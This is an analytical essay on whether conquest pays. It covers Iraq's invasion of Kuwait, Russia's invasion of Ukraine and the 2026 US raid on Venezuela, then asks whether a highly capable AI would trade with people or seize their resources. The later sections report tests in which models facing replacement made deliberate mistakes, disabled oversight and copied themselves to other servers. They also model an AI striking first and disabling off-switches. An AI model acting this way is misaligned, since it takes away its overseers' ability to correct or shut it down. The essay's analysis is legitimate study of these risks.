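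Meierding treats the German and Japanese attacks on oil fields in the Second World War as campaigns within wars that had begun for other reasons. That interpretation is harder to accept for Japan's decision in 1941 to also go to war with the United States and Britain after they had cut off its oil.

In a 2016 article for Good Authority, Meierding lists four reasons why captured oil is worth less than oil at home. Fighting damages wells and pipelines, and local people may sabotage what is left. Other governments may impose sanctions or send troops. Finally, conquest deters the foreign companies that many countries rely on to finance and run their oil industry, as she writes in Lawfare. American officials considered seizing Middle Eastern oil in 1975, after the first oil shock, and decided it would cost too much. A country can usually buy oil instead, and Meierding notes that states avoided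 classic oil wars both when a barrel cost less than $10 and when it cost more than $145.

She thinks the timing also mattered. European states had fought for spices and gold, but oil became valuable enough to fight over only around 1912. By then nationalism had made foreign rule harder to impose, and producing oil took far more capital than harvesting nutmeg in the Banda Islands.

Some minerals don't have this protection. Workers can dig coltan, the ore of a metal used in electronics, with hand tools, and traders can truck it out. UN experts reported in 2024 that the M23 rebels in eastern Congo were collecting about $800,000 a month in taxes on coltan around Rubaya, and that at least 150 tonnes had gone to neighbouring Rwanda. They also reported that Rwandan troops were fighting alongside the rebels, which Rwanda denies. The taxes come to less than $10 million a year, so they probably help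 pay for the war more than they explain why it began.

Meierding's definition excludes wars that concern oil but involve no attempt to seize it. Governments may fight to protect shipping routes, to stop a rival from controlling too much of the world's supply, or to install a government with a different oil policy. She allows that the United States may have invaded Iraq in 2003 for the last of these reasons. *Oil and the Decision to Invade Iraq* finds no compelling evidence in documents or memoirs that oil was prominent in the Bush administration's thinking. It still concludes that the invasion is hard to imagine without oil, because oil was a large part of why the Persian Gulf mattered to the United States.

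### Kuwait in 1990

In Meierding's account, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 comes closest to an oil war. Iraq owed about $80 billion after eight years of war with Iran. Kuwait was pumping more oil than its OPEC quota allowed, which pushed down the price. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, complained that every dollar drop in the price of a barrel cost his country $1 billion a year. Capturing Kuwait would leave Iraq with about a fifth of the world's known oil and might cancel some of its debts.

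The historian Daniel Chardell gives a different explanation in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), which draws on Iraqi archives. Saddam expected the decline of the Soviet Union to leave American power unchecked for about five years, until Japan and Germany restored a balance. He feared that the United States and Israel would use those years to bring him down. By the summer of 1990 he had decided that Kuwait was overproducing oil as part of their plot. He saw seizing its oil as a way to break up the plot, and told a visitor that autumn that the battle was "broader than Kuwait".

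The two explanations overlap, because a ruler who thinks rivals are using the oil price to destroy him wants control of the oil for his own survival as well as for the money. Meierding writes that Saddam expected the Americans to try to force him out of Kuwait but thought his regime would collapse if he did nothing. As in Fearon's example of the declining state, waiting looked worse to him than a risky war.

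Within four days of the invasion, the UN Security Council banned trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait, so Iraq could not legally sell the oil it had captured. An American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out after seven months, and the retreating troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Iraq then paid $52.4 billion in compensation and did not finish until 2022. A conqueror can easily sell captured oil on the world market unless other governments agree to shut it out. The threat of such sanctions is much weaker against the country that would normally organise them.

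### Smaller prizes and the rule against conquest

Kuwait survived as a state, as nearly every invaded country has since 1945. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared about every three years, by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's count. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she attributes the change to a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States promoted from Woodrow Wilson's presidency onwards. The United States had already finished expanding across North America, so it gave up little by supporting the norm.

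Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, doubts that the norm did much. Since 1945 states have rarely tried to conquer whole countries, but their seizures of small areas have not declined. Before 1945 a government that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Now it more often takes a small area quickly, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and hopes the victim will not think it worth a war. Altman therefore concludes that states are avoiding actions likely to start a war rather than respecting borders for their own sake. This fits condition 3 better than it fits a change in morals.

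The gamble can fail, as it did when Argentina seized the thinly defended Falkland Islands in 1982 and got a war with Britain. Altman has since extended his research to 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, and finds that the motive was often image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, likewise find that the material value of land explains little about why governments have seized it since 1945. Conditions 1 and 2 make conquest unprofitable, so they do little to prevent conquests undertaken for other reasons, such as an officer taking an empty island to impress people at home.

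### Russian gas and the invasion of Ukraine

Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 almost without fighting, much as Altman describes, although more than two million people lived there. *Pax Economica and Its Discontents* (2026) cites Crimea as the case that refuted the journalist Thomas Friedman's 2005 proposal that no two countries in the same global supply chain would ever fight each other. Ukrainian factories were then making engines for Russian helicopters and turbines for Russian warships. Ukraine stopped the deliveries, and Russia had to spend years developing replacements.

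In February 2022 Russia tried to take control of all of Ukraine. At the time, Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports, and oil and gas provided a similar share of the Russian government's revenue. Russia and the EU both had a great deal of trade to lose, so if the prospect of losing trade deters war, Russia should have hesitated.

But Russia had good reason to think the trade would survive an invasion. In 2015, a year after it took Crimea, European energy companies agreed to help build a second gas pipeline under the Baltic Sea to Germany. If Russia expected to sell gas to Germany whether or not it invaded Ukraine, that income would not have affected its decision. It could also hope that Europe's need for gas would keep the response mild, the danger Monteiro and Debs point to.

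The new routes also made Ukraine less important to Russian trade. Ukraine's pipelines carried about 104 billion cubic metres of Russian gas to Europe in 2011 and about 42 billion in 2021. Martin and colleagues found a similar effect, in which trade with other countries makes conflict with a neighbour less costly. Trade between Russia and Ukraine had already shrunk after 2014.

Scholars still dispute why Russia invaded Ukraine. Realists such as Mearsheimer blame the prospect of Ukraine joining NATO. Others point to a July 2021 essay in which Vladimir Putin called Russians and Ukrainians one people, or to the example a democratic Ukraine might set for Russians. Few consider resources the main reason, though Russia captured a lot of them. SecDev, a Canadian consultancy, estimated in 2022 that the occupied areas held energy and mineral deposits worth $12.4 trillion. Most of that was coal, which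 Russia already had in abundance, and the estimate left out the cost of mining it.

Russia gained less from the industry it captured. The siege of Mariupol wrecked two of Ukraine's largest steelworks. Russia also captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, but its six reactors have been shut down since September 2022. Kosenko and Liberman argue that a conqueror gains little after a destructive invasion, which fits the Donbas, where Russia has fought for years.

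Russia has lost far more in the war than it has plausibly gained. CSIS estimated that as many as 325,000 Russian soldiers had died by the end of 2025. Military spending rose from about 4% of GDP in 2021 to about 7% in 2024, and Western governments froze some $300 billion of the central bank's reserves. Russia's pipeline gas exports to Europe fell by about 80% in two years, and in 2023 Gazprom, the state gas company, made its first annual loss since 1999.

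These losses came too slowly to stop the war. High energy prices gave Russia a record trade surplus in 2022, and it found new buyers for its oil in China and India. Putin also answered to no one who could make him stop, so condition 6 was not met.

The war in Ukraine is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears, because Russia did not invade its big gas customers, Germany and Germany's neighbours. But it does show that a state's trade with rich countries may do little to protect its poorer neighbours. American envoys were still holding talks with both sides in November 2026. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that if Russia keeps part of Ukraine, other powers may be tempted to seize territory too, particularly if other countries recognise the transfer.

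### Venezuela in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. No American died. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as interim leader, and the United States took control of Venezuela's oil sales.

The Trump administration presented the raid as an action against drug trafficking and crime. Trump also claimed that Venezuela, whose governments had nationalised American companies' assets, had stolen oil from the United States. The economist Paul Krugman considers the raid a nineteenth-century resource grab. He notes in *Phillips O'Brien on Venezuela and More* that Trump said "oil" 27 times at one press conference and never said "democracy". Legal Planet's *Is Venezuela a “War For Oil”?* (2026) calls the attack clearly illegal but doubts that oil was the main reason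 for it.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Maduro's government had offered American companies a dominant stake in Venezuelan oil, and that the Trump administration had refused. If oil had been the only aim, the United States might have got much of it without a raid, though it may not have trusted Maduro to keep the deal.

Under the arrangement that followed, Venezuelan crude is sold on the open market and the money goes into an account that the US Treasury manages. Venezuelan officials then ask for approval to spend it. *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (Lee and Goodman, 2026) describes a State Department report on the account, released in November. Sales of oil, with small amounts of gold, minerals and fertiliser, brought in $12.26 billion. The United States had returned almost 99% of this by 30 September, and $168.6 million remained. Most of the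 money reached people and businesses in Venezuela through its commercial banks. About $133 million paid directly for government needs such as dialysis equipment, and $5 million went to a law firm in Miami.

The figures are the best evidence for the administration's case that it is supervising Venezuela's oil money rather than taking it. Clive, by contrast, expected his company to keep almost half of Bengal's revenue. Maduro's government had also faced little scrutiny over how it used its oil funds, so some Venezuelans may be better off. But the report doesn't name the 20 companies that bought the oil and gold, so it is hard to check whether any of them got a bargain. The power to approve spending is also valuable in itself, because it gives the United States leverage over whoever governs Venezuela.

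A second agreement, reached in August, could be worth far more to the United States. Mishra (2026), in *US secures access for majority control of 65bbbl of Venezuelan oil*, reports that Venezuela's interim authorities agreed to give the United States majority control of about 65 billion barrels of proven reserves. American companies would have to invest tens of billions of dollars in the country's run-down oil industry. Trump said the deal would substantially lower fuel prices for Americans.

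Krugman (2026), in *The Plot to Steal Venezuela's Oil*, argues that even complete success in taking the oil would hardly matter to the American economy. Venezuelan oil sold for about $70 a barrel, but it is thick and expensive to extract, so he considers $20 a barrel a generous estimate of the profit. The profit on 65 billion barrels would then be $1.3 trillion, or 0.8% of America's $167 trillion in wealth. He also expects no effect on oil prices for years, because new production takes a long time to build.

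Krugman mentions that the profit would arrive over many years but does not discount it. Applying the discount factor of 0.95 used throughout makes it much smaller. Venezuela pumped about 1 million barrels a day at the start of 2026, down from a peak of a little over 3 million in the 1990s.

| Output from the 65 billion barrels | Years to pump it all | Profit per year | Value today | Share of US wealth |
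|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million barrels a day | 178 | $7.3 billion | $146 billion | 0.09% |
| 3 million barrels a day | 59 | $21.9 billion | $417 billion | 0.25% |

The second row assumes that output triples at once, which nobody expects.

The prize is small relative to American wealth, so ordinary Americans have little to gain from it. Force may still have been profitable, because the raid cost little. But if Maduro's reported offer was genuine, American companies could have earned part of the profit through trade, and force added only the rest. The gains would also go mostly to a few companies and to a president who can claim a victory, which is a common way for condition 6 to fail.

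Keeping control of the oil may be more expensive. Krugman points out that almost every political faction in Venezuela outside the ruling group hates the deal, and that a later government could expropriate the companies after they have invested. To prevent that, the United States might have to keep an unpopular government in power by force. Portugal tried to hold its African colonies by force and was the poorest country in western Europe in 1973. The raid made this commitment problem worse, because a promise made under threat is likely to be broken once the threat is gone.

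Trump said on 2 November that the United States had "total control" of Venezuela and half the world's oil. Mendoza (2026), in *Trump Claims 'Total Control' of Venezuela*, finds that official figures on reserves and output support much less than that. The United States has not annexed any of the country, and Venezuelans still run its ministries. Fazal draws a similar line for Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States overthrew governments but left the borders alone. (Greenland is closer to the older pattern, because Trump wanted the territory itself and in January 2026 threatened European countries with tariffs over it, before backing down.)

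The raid was coercion, and what followed is best described as trade on forced terms. Venezuela sells its oil and gets most of the money, but it could not safely have refused the arrangement. Britain's informal control in the nineteenth century worked similarly. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, studies how empires of that period avoided formal conquest, which suggests that respect for borders can coexist with considerable domination.

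A freely elected Venezuelan government could turn the agreement into ordinary trade by choosing to keep it. The White House does not seem confident that such a government would. *US Warns Venezuela Opposition on Oil Deals* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that US officials have told the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, not to disturb the American contracts. A Pentagon office owns 35% of the largest venture.

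## What a highly capable AI would gain by taking instead of trading

Most of the conquerors in earlier sections needed the people they conquered. The East India Company taxed Bengal's farmers, and Germany ran French factories with French workers. A highly capable AI might eventually not need people at all. If it wanted resources for goals that people don't share, it could trade for them or take them, and writers on AI disagree about which would gain it more. No historical case settles this, so they rely on simple models, forecasts and a few measurements of what AI can do.

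### When work becomes cheap

An invader today gets only part of a country's wealth, because much of it lies in people's skills (condition 1). The United States could probably defeat Mexico, but Mexico's land and minerals would hardly repay the cost of occupying it, and the war would ruin a valuable trading partner. Some writers on AI expect this to change once machines do most work more cheaply than people. Wages would fall, and income would go to the owners of whatever AI still needed, such as land, energy, chips and data centres. A conqueror could seize these and bring its own AI to do the work.

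Suppose a country earns 100 a year, 70 from work and 30 from property. A conqueror who can take only the property gets 30 a year and spends 10 holding it, so the prize is worth 400, as in the first section. If AI cuts earnings from human work to 5 and property earns the other 95, the prize is worth 1,700. With the same 70% chance of winning and a war that costs 100, the value of attacking rises from 180 to 1,090, while trade is still worth 200.

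A human government with obedient AI would face the same temptation, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on the AI's goals. Binder (2026) also warns in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", with governments no longer needing their own citizens as taxpayers or soldiers.

### Gains from trade and gains from theft

Economists have long had a reason to expect trade between very unequal partners. According to the theory of comparative advantage, both can gain if each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, even if one is worse at producing everything.

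*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* explains why this may not protect people. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person uses half the energy needed to make the hamburgers. The AI uses 10 joules to get a video that it would have needed 20 joules to make.

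The AI saves 10 joules by trading, but it would gain far more by taking the person's energy, because it could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person uses to make one. The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and doesn't cover robbery.

According to the essay, if the person could make 100 videos a day and the world would last only one day, the AI would try to take the energy even with one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. The example's numbers actually give a threshold of about one in 1,000, because the AI would be giving up 1,000 joules of savings from trade for a chance at 1 million. Losing those savings is still a very weak deterrent. If the AI had an even chance of success, it would have to lose about 499,000 joules in the attempt before trade became the better choice. The correction therefore doesn't change the essay's conclusion that comparative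 advantage leads to trade only if something else already protects people from theft.

Even if the AI never stole anything, people might not earn enough to live on. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares buying sunlight from a superintelligent AI to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. That is about the same fraction of his $170 billion as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Arnault might enjoy the cookie, but he wouldn't pay $77 if he could get one for less. Comparative advantage supports human wages only while the AI's own time is scarce, and more chips and power would let it run more copies of itself.

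### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect AI to take what it wants often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that this is because people can't tell ants what they want, and ants may not be able to remember a promise. Ants could provide useful services, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing pests off crops or leaving a kitchen when asked, and people can't get most of these by force. She guesses that a million ants would work for about $5 of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. AI can communicate with people, so an inability to communicate wouldn't prevent trade between them.

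Critics reply that even if ants could talk, they couldn't understand most jobs, and that people might be just as unable to understand what a far more capable AI wanted. Grace thinks useful trades can be very simple, such as agreeing to move somewhere else in return for being left alive. But an AI wouldn't offer people more to move than the resources it would need to remove them, so if it could remove them easily, it would offer very little.

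The critics also point out that humans can't build a machine to replace an ant, while an AI might be able to build one to replace a person. Grace accepts that AI will probably do everything people can at some point, and that people would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. She adds that AI could become very powerful before then, so people might remain useful in some niches for a while. Her argument shows that trade would be possible, but not that an AI would gain more from it than from theft.

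### How much work AI can already do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how quickly AI is learning to do paid work. The index contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

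In October 2025 the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newer Fable 5.2. Part of the earlier rise came from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, but a sixteenfold increase in about a year is still remarkable.

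However, Mazeika and colleagues left a great deal of work out of the index, including physical labour, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. Every project also came with a complete brief, while an employee often has to work out what needs doing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her organisation, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

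Condition 1 therefore still holds for most of the economy, though less securely for work done at a computer. It would fail if AI could also do most physical work for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

### Whether an AI would need people

A human occupier needs the occupied population to keep working, which limits how much it can take (condition 2). Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this reasoning to an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and that nobody can punish or escape. If the AI takes everything, people have less reason to produce, so it gets less in later years. A patient AI would therefore tax people and leave them enough to keep producing.

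In an invented example, the AI can either collect 40 a year in tax, or take 100 at once and then get only 20 a year. The table uses the usual discount factor of 0.95. Its second row assumes the AI doesn't need human workers and can earn 60 a year by running the seized land and factories itself.

| | Value of taxing people | Value of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| AI depends on human work | 800 | 480 |
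| AI can run production alone | 800 | 1,240 |

Thompson's result depends on the first row's assumption that the AI's income falls once people lose everything. He expects an AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. That patience protects people under the first row's assumption, but under the second row's, it makes taking everything even more attractive.

Even in the first row, the AI takes part of what people produce and gives them nothing in return. Thompson accepts that the same logic covers an AI that enslaves people and looks after them only because healthy workers produce more. This is closer to occupied France than to commercial peace. Depending on people gives an AI a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to pay them.

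Thompson describes one way people could get paid. If an AI has only one chance to take their goods, they can produce just enough to survive, so that it has to pay in advance for anything more. But they would all have to limit their production, and they might not have outside help like the food relief that let Belgians refuse to work for Germany.

He also suggests that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit the damage it did to them. This is less convincing, because an AI that had no use for human labour could still want the land and energy that people use. People would also have to pay with something the AI couldn't get more easily by taking it.

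### Chips, power and repairs in 2026

AI still depends heavily on people. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose self-sufficiency as a milestone. An AI population would be self-sufficient if it could survive and grow after every human had died. It would have to run its power plants, repair its machines, mine raw materials and make new chips.

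In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when this might happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median forecast is fifty years. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it.

Chip making is hard to take over because much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Lee imagines every worker in the industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than the industry can supply, so training AI on this knowledge would be very profitable. She also expects more capable systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

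The rest of the supply chain depends on people in thousands of places. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or fix a problem at a mine in Chile. Lee expects specialised machines to do most of each job while a person stays nearby to do the last 1%. Binder calculates that even if AI could do all human cognitive work today, doubling electricity generation would take about four years.

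Manufacturers build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is controlling them, and Binder agrees. He notes that remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work when a competent operator directs them. Anthropic reports that its latest models have made substantial progress on robotics tests, which suggests that control is improving.

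Lee is more worried about hands and durability. A human hand has a far better sense of touch than a robot's, and a human body can work for decades. If factories made 20,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, they would make about 20 million in ten years. But if each robot broke down after a week, keeping 20 million working would require about a billion repairs a year. Binder's estimate that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks assumes that it works around the clock, so it depends on making robots more durable.

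Binder also argues that a few tasks only humans can do would barely slow an automated economy. If people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't show that AI could do without people, because even a fast-growing economy could stop if nobody did the tasks that need them.

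Condition 2 therefore holds in 2026, at least in the sense that an AI couldn't keep production going without people. But it could weaken long before AI became fully self-sufficient. Cotra and Lee both expect an earlier stage at which AI has all the expertise and needs people only to do physical tasks, which it would direct through an earpiece. Lee thinks this would still take tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. If she is right, an AI's dependence on those workers would do little to protect anyone else.

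### What a fight would cost an AI

Conflicting goals don't make war inevitable. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* cites Fearon's theory and points out that economists already assume people have different goals, yet people usually prefer bargaining to fighting.

But a bargain can avoid war and still leave the weaker side with almost nothing. In Fearon's $100 example, suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning and a fight would cost it $1. Fighting is then worth $98 to the AI, so people could keep at most $2 by agreement.

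An AI would lose much more than that in a war today (condition 3). AI and people use the same power grids, data centres and chip plants, so damage to these would hurt both. Brooks's argument about production networks implies that even undamaged chip plants might soon stop for lack of parts.

Automation could greatly reduce this loss. Binder uses data on what 402 American industries buy from each other to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. At that rate, a war that destroyed half its machines would set it back only about a year. The same robots that made human work cheap would also let an AI do without people and rebuild quickly, so all three conditions could fail at the same time.

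People can also make theft less worthwhile by punishing it. The penalties Thompson lists include fines and limits on electricity or computing power. Some require an AI to have something to lose, perhaps through legal rights to property. In Thompson's model, people punish a theft only if ignoring it would be worse for them than responding, so an AI could go unpunished for small thefts, as states hope to for the small land seizures that Altman studied.

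Rival AIs might protect people even if no government could. Thompson describes a "market for theft", in which people who lose too much move to the territory of an AI that takes less. The AI they leave loses their future output, so it has a reason to take less too. This works only if people can leave and take their wealth with them. Skilled workers might be able to, but the owner of a farm or a data centre can't take it along, so competition would offer the least protection where condition 1 had already failed. Rivals might also agree to divide up what people own, like the cartel of great powers that Kautsky imagined.

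Condition 3 probably holds for now, because an AI that tried to seize resources would run a high risk of failure and would endanger equipment it can't yet replace. The condition would no longer hold if an AI could expect to win, rebuild without human help, and face no rival willing to oppose it.

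## Whether trade between humans and AI would last

An AI that gains from trade now may still attack if it expects people to switch it off later. Profitable trade keeps the peace only if both sides expect it to continue (condition 4), can rely on each other's promises (condition 5), and let those who would lose from a conflict influence the decision whether to fight (condition 6).

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply commercial peace theory to this problem. They argue that people would be safer if the law let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. In the abstract of their 2024 draft, they wrote that these rights would bring peace for the same reasons that economic interdependence brings peace between states.

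### Why each side would attack

Under current law an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't pursue its own goals after a shutdown, so it has a reason to resist. Some models already resist replacement in tests. When researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them, the models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight and tried to copy themselves to other servers.

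Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to stop the other side permanently. Humans could attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

| | Humans ignore the AI | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI ignores humans | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

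Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment don't help, because the AI already expects people to do it as much harm as they can.

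A ban on deleting AIs might not help either. Suppose the ban leaves an AI that works for its owner with 1,500 and the humans with 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and the humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement fails, because humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to stop it fighting. That would leave them with at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving it alone. They would also be tempted to take back what they gave.

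### Making trade worth more than attack

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power that it can use as it likes. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3 and is small enough for courts to enforce. Property rights let the AI keep its earnings, and the right to sue for damage makes it harder for people to extort those earnings from it. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring.

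This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discounting is very light. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000. At the discount factor of 0.95 a year used throughout, the two sides would need at least 86 trades of this size every year. If trade also had a 5% chance of ending each year, the same 86 trades a year would be worth only about 2,500, half as much as attacking. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show how much the argument depends on condition 4.

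The model also assumes that an attacker loses everything it earned earlier. But an AI that had already used the computing power it bought could attack without losing that benefit, so only the prospect of future trade would restrain it. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation in their model requires the game to have no fixed end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would want to attack just before it. Expecting that, each would want to attack before the previous trade, and so on back to the present. The shrinking value of human work could give them a rough idea of when trade would end.

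How soon that happens depends partly on what AI is short of. An AI short of chips could gain by paying people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. But they do need energy, so an AI short of energy might compete with them for it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which would still risk something by attacking. A much stronger AI might defeat people with trivial losses and need nothing from them. They write that humans are "dead either way" if the first candidates for rights are that strong.

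Rights don't guarantee peace even with moderate AIs, because an AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose granting rights early, while people could still dominate AIs, because giving up that advantage would be a believable sign of good intentions.

The evidence cited that trade reduces violence includes several of the studies of states covered earlier and research on smaller groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results make it plausible that trade softens hostility, but neither group in an Indian city could copy itself or learn within a few years to do without the other, as AI might.

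### Would AIs respect human property?

Some writers think people could be safe even if they had no work to sell. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that AIs would value a stable legal order because they need one to make long-term plans. He adds that AIs would themselves become obsolete as better models appeared, so if they made it normal to rob the weak and outdated, newer AIs might rob them. Barnett compares people in that position to today's pensioners, who keep their savings although they could not defend them by force.

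The comparison leaves out that pensioners vote and that most workers expect to become pensioners. No AI expects to become human, so ageing AIs could support a rule that protects only old AIs. An AI that could keep upgrading itself might not worry about obsolescence.

Assadi (2026) argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs that owned property would have a reason to leave human owners alone, because seizing one owner's property would make everyone else fear being next, and investment would collapse. He thinks this is the main reason the other 49 states don't take Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion, though they could easily do so by force. He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops and the economy collapsed, though civil war also caused much of the damage.

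AIs could still agree on a rule that suited them better, such as respecting only each other's property. Assadi doubts that they would unite against people, because most natural dividing lines between groups don't lead to war. He adds that giving AIs rights would make the line between them and humans less important, whereas AIs without rights might behave like rebelling slaves and treat all free people as enemies. He also argues that even much better organised AIs might not rob people, just as Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach.

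But Amazon and the ice cream seller are subject to the same government. The United States took most of its land from Native Americans while settlers' own titles stayed secure enough to attract heavy investment. Startup Daily recounts that colonisers claimed Australia as *terra nullius*, or no one's land, a legal fiction that lasted until 1992. People can evidently learn whose property is safe and invest accordingly. Assadi may be right to reply that expelling the Cherokee hurt the United States by making other tribes less willing to trust its offers, but the United States kept the land.

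He also points out that conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. This is limited comfort, because a conqueror can leave people their property and still take much of the income from it, as the East India Company did in Bengal.

### The Tasmanian case

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything clearly served the conqueror's interests. In his account, rising seas cut Tasmanians off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and they gradually lost most of their technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. The Europeans slaughtered the Tasmanians in a brief war and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they died out.

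Parts of this account are wrong. The Tasmanians did not die out. Thousands of their descendants live today, many of them descended from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on nearby islands. Negotiation was also possible. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, travelled the island with Aboriginal companions and persuaded most of the survivors to stop fighting. About 200 people went to Flinders Island, where disease killed most of them. In 1846 some of those still alive petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had kept their side of an agreement with the colonial governor.

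The problem in Tasmania therefore seems to have been more that the stronger side had little reason to honour a bargain than that nobody could make one. This lack of incentive is a failure of condition 5, and being able to talk to an AI would not prevent it.

Assadi concludes that people are in most danger if a separate and far stronger society of AIs appears suddenly. He puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%, and otherwise expects AIs to join the human economy gradually and come to depend on its laws. He wrote this when AIs still struggled to book flights, and they have improved very quickly since. Even gradual entry may not protect people. The East India Company traded in India under local rulers for about 150 years before it conquered Bengal.

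### Promises from a growing power

The hardest problem is that AIs may keep getting stronger. In the earlier example of a declining state, fighting at once was worth 12 and waiting at most 6.7. If the state's chance of winning next year were 10% instead of 40%, waiting would be worth at most 1. People in that position would have a strong reason to shut AIs down early, and AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

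Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that sudden jumps in AI ability are especially dangerous, because gradual change leaves time to adjust the terms of a bargain. Some bargains would also change the balance of power. Letting an AI improve itself makes it stronger and a working off-switch makes it weaker, so neither side can easily concede these points.

Salib and Goldstein reply that fear of a rising power leads to war when one side can gain only at the other's expense, and that trade avoids this because both sides gain. This is their weakest reply, because peace was also better than war for both of Fearon's states, but the rising state could not commit to sharing the benefits later. Trade increases the benefits to be shared, but it does not make a promise to share them more credible.

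Their practical proposals are stronger. An AI with property has something to lose, so the law could punish it for breaking rules. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. Penalties would depend on how much power an AI stood to gain, since the violation might not yet have harmed anyone. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were about to lose a war with AIs. Losing that production would hurt AIs much more than people. But AIs would have good reason to disable the system first, just as they would an off-switch.

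No outside power could enforce a peace agreement between humans and AIs, except perhaps other AIs, which might have interests of their own. American troops played that role after 1945, making it safe for France to let Germany recover. Salib and Goldstein accept that a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts. Courts could enforce small trades, but only while the stronger side left them alone.

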